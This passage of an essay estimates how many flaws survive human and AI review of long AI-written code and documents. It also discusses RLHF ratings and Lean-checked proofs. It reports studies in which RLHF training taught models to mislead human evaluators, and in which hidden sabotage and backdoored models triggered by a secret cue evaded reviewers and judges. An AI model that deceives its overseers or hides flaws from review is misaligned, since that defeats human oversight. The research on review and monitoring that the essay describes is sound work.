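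Combining AI systems helps because they miss different errors. The best system Litvak tested caught 71 of the 100 errors, while all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Combining the systems' reports presumably also combines their false alarms, which Litvak didn't count.

Sometimes AI also helps write the answer key. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 software patches. AI agents applied the labelling rules, and the three authors each checked 30 patches. One of the tested models also classified some of the material. If an AI reviewer and the AI that prepares the key miss the same defects, the measured detection rate will be too high.

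*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes the clearest comparison of people and AI on the same professional documents. Gertz and colleagues planted errors in radiology reports and gave 200 reports to GPT-4 and to doctors. Senior radiologists caught 89 percent of the errors, GPT-4 83 percent, and the other doctors 80 percent. These rates are weak evidence of how well people or AI would catch reasoning errors in a long report, because the fastest human reader needed only 25 seconds per report and the planted errors included spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right.

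### No full inspection so far

No published study appears to have put a long AI-written program or document through a full formal inspection. The experiments with human reviewers resemble one only in part:

| Study | Readers per item | Time | What the reader could check against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 1 | About 6 to 11 minutes per function | Written requirements |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, first study | 1 | One-hour session with several tasks | The agent's log and screenshots |
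| McAleese and colleagues | 1 | About 50 minutes per answer | The user's question |
| Tufano and colleagues | 1 | About 42 minutes per program | A description of the program |

The emergency physicians and the developers in the security sessions also worked alone, as part of an ordinary writing or coding task. None of these studies had separate roles, a moderator or a meeting.

Lack of time doesn't explain all the misses. The developers in Tufano's study reviewed roughly 360 lines an hour, slower than Aetna's code inspection meetings. OpenAI's contractors spent most of an hour on a short piece of code and still caught fewer bugs than the AI did.

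A team would probably do better than one person, but not on every defect. On the hardest of the six coding tasks, each programmer had about an 8 percent chance of fixing the silent defect. Three programmers working independently would all fail to fix it about 78 percent of the time.

An inspection of AI-written work would also need somebody to act as the author, answering questions and correcting defects. The person who wrote the prompt knows what they wanted but may not know why the AI chose a particular solution. The prompt can help, since it is sometimes the nearest thing to a specification. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 14 of 32 software practitioners used the prompt while reviewing code, either as a requirement to check against or as background.

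### Attention, trust and speed

Khojah and colleagues planted faults in code and tracked participants' eyes while they read four files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. Participants looked longer at passages labeled as AI-written, up to 60 percent longer for more complex code, although people had written all of it. Looking longer may help reviewers find defects, but this experiment can't show whether it did, because the researchers deliberately didn't count how many of the faults participants found.

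Clinicians in *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* reported checking an average of 70 percent of AI-drafted content, and those who trusted the tools more tended to check less. Many of the 1,503 Americans surveyed in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) also said they check AI output. But the coding experiment shows that a person can check everything and still miss most of the errors. According to *From authoring to editing*, studies of AI scribes in use have mostly measured documentation time and workload rather than whether physicians catch errors in the notes.

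*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers human review of pull requests at 224 organisations. About 80 percent of pull requests without detectable AI use had a formal review by a person other than the author. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with AI use. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36 percent of their early 2024 level for pull requests with AI use and to 46 percent for the others. Reviewers may be reading less carefully, the code may have fewer problems, or AI reviewers may be dealing with problems first.

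*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looks for defects that escaped review at one company by checking whether a pull request's author soon submitted a bug fix. Authors submitted a fix within seven days 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled pull requests than after others. They also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, so the extra fixes seem to reflect more activity in general rather than more mistakes. The measure is crude because a later fix may be unrelated to the earlier change. It also misses fixes by other people and defects that took longer than two weeks to appear.

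## How many flaws would remain in a long AI output

Any estimate of how many flaws would survive an inspection of a long AI output is a projection from rates measured on other work. Suppose an AI writes a 100-page technical manual containing N = 40 flaws, and reviewers catch each flaw with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

flaws left on average = N × (1 − p)

chance that none is left = p^N

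| Catch rate | Flaws left on average | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 24 | practically zero |
| 60% | 16 | about 1 in 750 million |
| 85% | 6 | 0.15% |
| 95% | 2 | 13% |
| 99% | 0.4 | 67% |
| 99.7% | 0.1 | about 90% |

Programmers caught 39 percent of the silent defects in an agent's code, Boehm and Basili's rule of thumb is 60 percent, and Jones's average for code inspections is 85 percent. A 90 percent chance of a manual with no remaining flaws would require catching 99.7 percent of them, and no industrial inspection rate comes close to that. Even the 93 percent reported for IBM Respond, which is probably too high, would give only a 5 percent chance.

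The last column depends heavily on the assumption that each flaw is caught or missed independently. If half of all reviews catch 99 percent of flaws and the other half catch 71 percent, the average is still 85 percent, with 6 flaws remaining on average, but the chance of a clean manual rises to 33 percent. Flaws that are hard for everyone to see lower that chance, and if no reviewer can see 6 of the 40, it is zero.

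### Repairs and length

Repairs also introduce flaws. At Jones's average rate of 7 new flaws per 100 repairs, a review that catches 85 percent of flaws leaves 8.4 instead of 6, and one that catches 60 percent leaves 17.7 instead of 16.

AI repairs may go wrong about as often. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, when AI reviewers correctly rejected a buggy program, their proposed fix passed the tests 93 percent of the time, but only 85 percent on the programs with the strongest tests. A failed fix leaves a flaw, whether it is the old bug or a new one. If 15 percent of repairs fail, the review that catches 85 percent of flaws ends with about 11. False alarms can add flaws too, because some of the edits that the AI reviewers proposed for correct programs broke them.

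If the number of flaws per page stays constant, the remainder grows in proportion to length, and a clean result soon becomes unrealistic:

| Pages | Flaws | Left at 60% | Left at 85% | Catch rate needed for a 90% chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 97.4% |
| 100 | 40 | 16 | 6 | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 400 | 160 | 60 | 99.97% |

Assuming a constant error density may be too optimistic. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on biographies of 183 people at different lengths. About 5.5 percent of the facts were wrong in 100-word biographies and 9.5 percent in 500-word ones. If the number of facts grew in proportion to the number of words, the longer biographies had nearly nine times as many errors. The error rate rose mainly because the model ran out of facts it knew reliably. Accuracy fell less when the model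 wrote about several topics, so a long manual that covers many subjects may stay closer to constant density than a long essay on one subject. GPT-4o is an old model, and current ones probably make fewer errors at every length.

### Reasons to expect a lower catch rate

AI output may have no author who can explain what a passage was meant to do, but no experiment appears to have measured how much this lowers the catch rate. The nearest evidence is *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 239 software practitioners. In it, 29 percent said unclear ownership was a reason to pause a review when an AI had written the change, compared with 15 percent when a person had. Respondents also said they demanded more evidence from AI, and 44 percent would block an AI's change if they still had doubts, compared with 19 percent for a person's. These answers suggest that reviewers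 notice the missing author and try to compensate, but they don't show whether reviewers succeed.

There is better evidence that fluent, convincing output lowers the catch rate. It comes from a study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a "reward model" to predict people's ratings and then adjusts the AI to score well on those predictions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge answers that an AI gave to questions about long passages before and after this training. With a general-purpose reward model, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 47 to 70 percent, while the AI's accuracy barely changed. On programming problems, the share of wrong programs that people accepted rose by 18 percentage points. After training, the AI's programs were harder to read and had fewer of the common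 mistakes that people check for.

The models in that experiment were small, and readers had only three minutes per answer or ten per program, so the size of the effect may be different in a careful inspection. Code complexity also seems to matter. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which 385 developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex, but labelling code as AI-written made no clear difference.

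Volume is a problem because inspections are slow. At Aetna's pace, a program of 10,000 statements would need about 19 hours of code inspection meetings, and at the pace of IBM's systems programmers it would need several times as long. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects in which the number of lines added rose by 281 percent in the first month after a project adopted an AI agent, though the increase faded after two months. It also cites data from over 10,000 developers showing that teams with high AI adoption spent 91 percent more time reviewing each change. The time spent per line may still have fallen if the changes also grew.

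Yu, Jia and colleagues' *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) examined records of actual reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code. These reviewers approved 30 percent of changes in the first half of their reviews and 37 percent in the second. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between their earliest and latest reviews. The agents may have improved over the same months, which would justify some of this shift. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61 percent of agents' pull requests in popular projects, although a maintainer can read a change without recording a review.

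By contrast, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of agents' merged changes that no human had reviewed fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, the same as for people's changes. But for 40 percent of agents' changes, the only person who examined the code was the one who had asked for it, and who may have misunderstood the task in the same way as the agent. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that people go through 12 percent more rounds of comments on AI-written code, which could mean either more care or more problems. None of these records includes a catch rate.

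### Reasons to expect a higher catch rate

Automated tests can catch some of what reviewers miss, though a manual or a legal brief may have no such tests. If tests find 40 percent of the remaining flaws, which is typical of the single tests in Jones's table, the 6 flaws left by an 85 percent review drop to 3.6. But agents usually run tests before anyone reviews their code, so those tests may have already caught the easy flaws. Shen and colleagues counted 14,446 agent-written patches that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests, and 18.6 percent failed a stricter set.

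AI reviewers are another extra stage, and the most relevant measure of them is how often they catch flaws that people have missed. Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) come close to measuring this in *CR-Bench-v2*. They took 174 bugs that users had reported in open-source projects and gave AI reviewers the pull requests that had introduced them. The projects had merged these pull requests, so any human reviewers had presumably missed the bugs. The best systems, which used GPT-5-generation models, found about a third. Newer models may do better. On the other hand, the study left out bugs that an AI judged impossible to spot from the code change.

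Shen and colleagues tested three newer models, all versions of Claude 5.5, as reviewers of patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. Across all models and settings, the reviewers rejected 41 percent of the wrong patches and 9 percent of the correct ones. The best setting caught 55 percent of the wrong patches. The true detection rate may be higher, because for 32 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, the stricter tests may have checked for something the task didn't require. The most expensive model cost less than nine cents per review on average.

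These stages together could make up for a mediocre human review:

| Stage | Flaws left if people catch 60% | Flaws left if people catch 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | 16 | 6 |
| Tests that catch 40% of the rest | 9.6 | 3.6 |
| AI review that catches a third of the rest | 6.4 | 2.4 |

An ordinary review followed by tests and an AI reviewer would thus leave about as many flaws as a good formal inspection alone. This estimate assumes that the stages don't tend to miss the same flaws, though they often do. The estimate also makes 85 percent a more plausible figure for the whole process than for a person reading alone.

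AI reviewers may add most where people wouldn't look at all, since people catch no flaws in files they don't read. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Several were impressed that the AI had read the code behind a paper, and one remarked that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the code. These are individual comments and don't measure a catch rate.

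Regeneration also takes little effort, but no study appears to have measured whether it leaves fewer flaws than repair. Suppose reviewers of the 100-page manual find 34 flaws, each on a different page, and have the AI rewrite those 34 pages. At 0.4 flaws per page, the new pages contain about 14 flaws. Rewriting also removes about 2 flaws that the reviewers had missed, so the manual ends up with about 18, compared with 8.4 after ordinary repairs. Regeneration therefore leaves fewer flaws than repair only if someone reviews the new pages as carefully as the old ones or the second attempt is much better than the first.

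### Flaws that someone has hidden

All these projections cover only accidental defects. IBM's programmers weren't trying to get mistakes past the inspectors, so the inspection data don't show how often inspectors would catch mistakes that someone had tried to hide.

An average of 85 percent could mean that reviewers always catch 34 of the 40 flaws and never catch the other 6. A person or AI trying to hide a flaw would choose one like those 6, which reviewers would always miss. So even a very high catch rate for accidental flaws offers little protection against sabotage. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which an AI judge was right only 55 percent of the time about security patches built to deceive it.

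Methods that work on deliberate deception may not work on other flaws. A detector that reads a model's internal activity had been almost perfect at recognising flawed programs from a model trained to write them when given a secret cue. Wen and colleagues found that it did no better than chance on misleading answers that their own model had learned to give without anyone intending it.

### One serious flaw or twenty small ones

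If 2 of the 40 flaws in the manual are serious, a review that catches 85 percent of flaws regardless of severity has a 28 percent chance of missing at least one of the serious ones. A reviewer who finds all 38 minor flaws and neither serious one catches 95 percent of the flaws, but the manual would be safer with a reviewer who finds only 20, including both serious ones.

AI reviewers may be better at catching the most serious flaws. The two best models that Pereira and colleagues tested caught 46 and 49 percent of high-severity bugs but only 27 and 26 percent of medium-severity ones.

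AI-written code may also have a different mix of flaws. *AIRA* (2026) compared 300 files from agents' pull requests with 300 from older human projects. The AI files had fewer findings in total (252 vs. 279) but more high-severity ones (80 vs. 61). A gap of that size could be due to chance, and there was almost no difference in Python. If the difference is real, a company's risk could rise even as its defect count fell.

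### How much a clean review proves

People who approve an AI output, or rate outputs to train a model, usually act on the flaws they can see. Finding no flaws in a short output is fairly good evidence that it has none. If half of all short answers contain one flaw and reviewers catch 85 percent of those flaws, 87 percent of the answers that pass are clean. If reviewers catch only 60 percent, 71 percent of the answers that pass are clean.

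A review that finds no flaws in a long output is often a careless one. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 long outputs are flawless and the other 950 contain dozens of flaws each. An attentive reviewer will almost always find something in a flawed output, but suppose one review in ten is so hasty that it finds nothing. Then 95 flawed outputs pass along with the 50 flawless ones, so only about a third of the outputs that pass are flawless.

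Training on human ratings can make the problem worse, because the AI learns to avoid only the flaws that raters notice. Suppose the manual has 20 easy flaws, which raters catch 90 percent of the time, and 20 hard ones, which they catch 30 percent of the time. Training then removes 15 of the easy flaws and none of the hard ones:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the manual | 40 | 25 |
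| Found by reviewers | 24 | 10.5 |
| Missed by reviewers | 16 | 14.5 |
| Catch rate | 60% | 42% |

The manual has improved, but by less than the reviewers will think. They find fewer than half as many flaws as before, while the number they miss has hardly changed. These numbers are invented, but Wen and colleagues' trained programs changed in much the same way. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a related result in which, after RLHF, more than 80 percent of an AI's answers got the top satisfaction rating, while all four kinds of misleading language the researchers measured became more frequent.

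### Ranking two outputs

RLHF raters usually judge which of two outputs is better, and they don't need to find every flaw to do that correctly. If one manual has 40 flaws and another has 20, a rater with a 60 percent chance of catching each flaw will find more in the worse manual about 99.9 percent of the time. A rater with only a 30 percent chance will still choose correctly about 95 percent of the time.

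Training also tolerates many wrong labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a reward model did nearly as well as usual when 25 percent of its training labels were random. In Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be reversed before the reward model's average preference for the better answer fell by half.

The reply is weaker when the two outputs have similar numbers of flaws. If one manual has 40 flaws and the other has 36, the same rater, who catches 60 percent of flaws, picks the better one only about 71 percent of the time, counting ties as coin tosses. Mistakes on close pairs also do the most damage. When Wu reversed 30 percent of the labels, the signal survived fairly well if the reversed labels were on the clearest pairs, but almost disappeared if they were on the closest ones.

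Systematic mistakes are a bigger problem than random ones. Suppose manual A has 20 hard flaws and manual B has 10 easy ones. Raters with the catch rates above find 6 in A and 9 in B, so they tend to prefer A, which has twice as many. Asking more raters doesn't help if they all find the same flaws hard. In the usual mathematical model of such ratings, the chance that people prefer A depends on the difference between the two rewards:

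P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses this model to show how a reward model learns a bias that raters share. If the bias raises raters' preference for one answer from 50 to 53 percent, the reward model learns to score that answer about 0.12 higher, and training then pushes the AI towards answers like it.

A correct ranking also doesn't show that the winner is good enough to use. The better of the two manuals in the first example still has 20 flaws. So ratings that are adequate for improving a model can still be insufficient for approving its output.

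### Proofs that a machine checks

Some mathematics now relies mainly on software rather than human readers to catch errors. Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, checks every step mechanically, so the length of a proof hardly matters. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), OpenAI used Lean to formalise its 2026 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One reader asked how certain the result was if the checker itself might have bugs. Another replied that such bugs rarely matter in practice and that a mistake in translating the problem into Lean was a more likely source of error.

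*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes one such mistake in an OpenAI manuscript. The manuscript has a theorem about two-dimensional objects, but the Lean version omits the two-dimensional requirement, as OpenAI's own documentation acknowledges. Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant.

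Qiu and colleagues gave six AI models 197 pairs of informal and formal statements from real projects and asked whether the statements in each pair matched. The best model misjudged about 17 percent of the pairs. Checking statements takes much less reading than checking a full proof. The statement of the main theorem in a project on Brownian motion (random movement) depends on 227 linked items, but a tool narrowed these down to 14 that a person would need to check.
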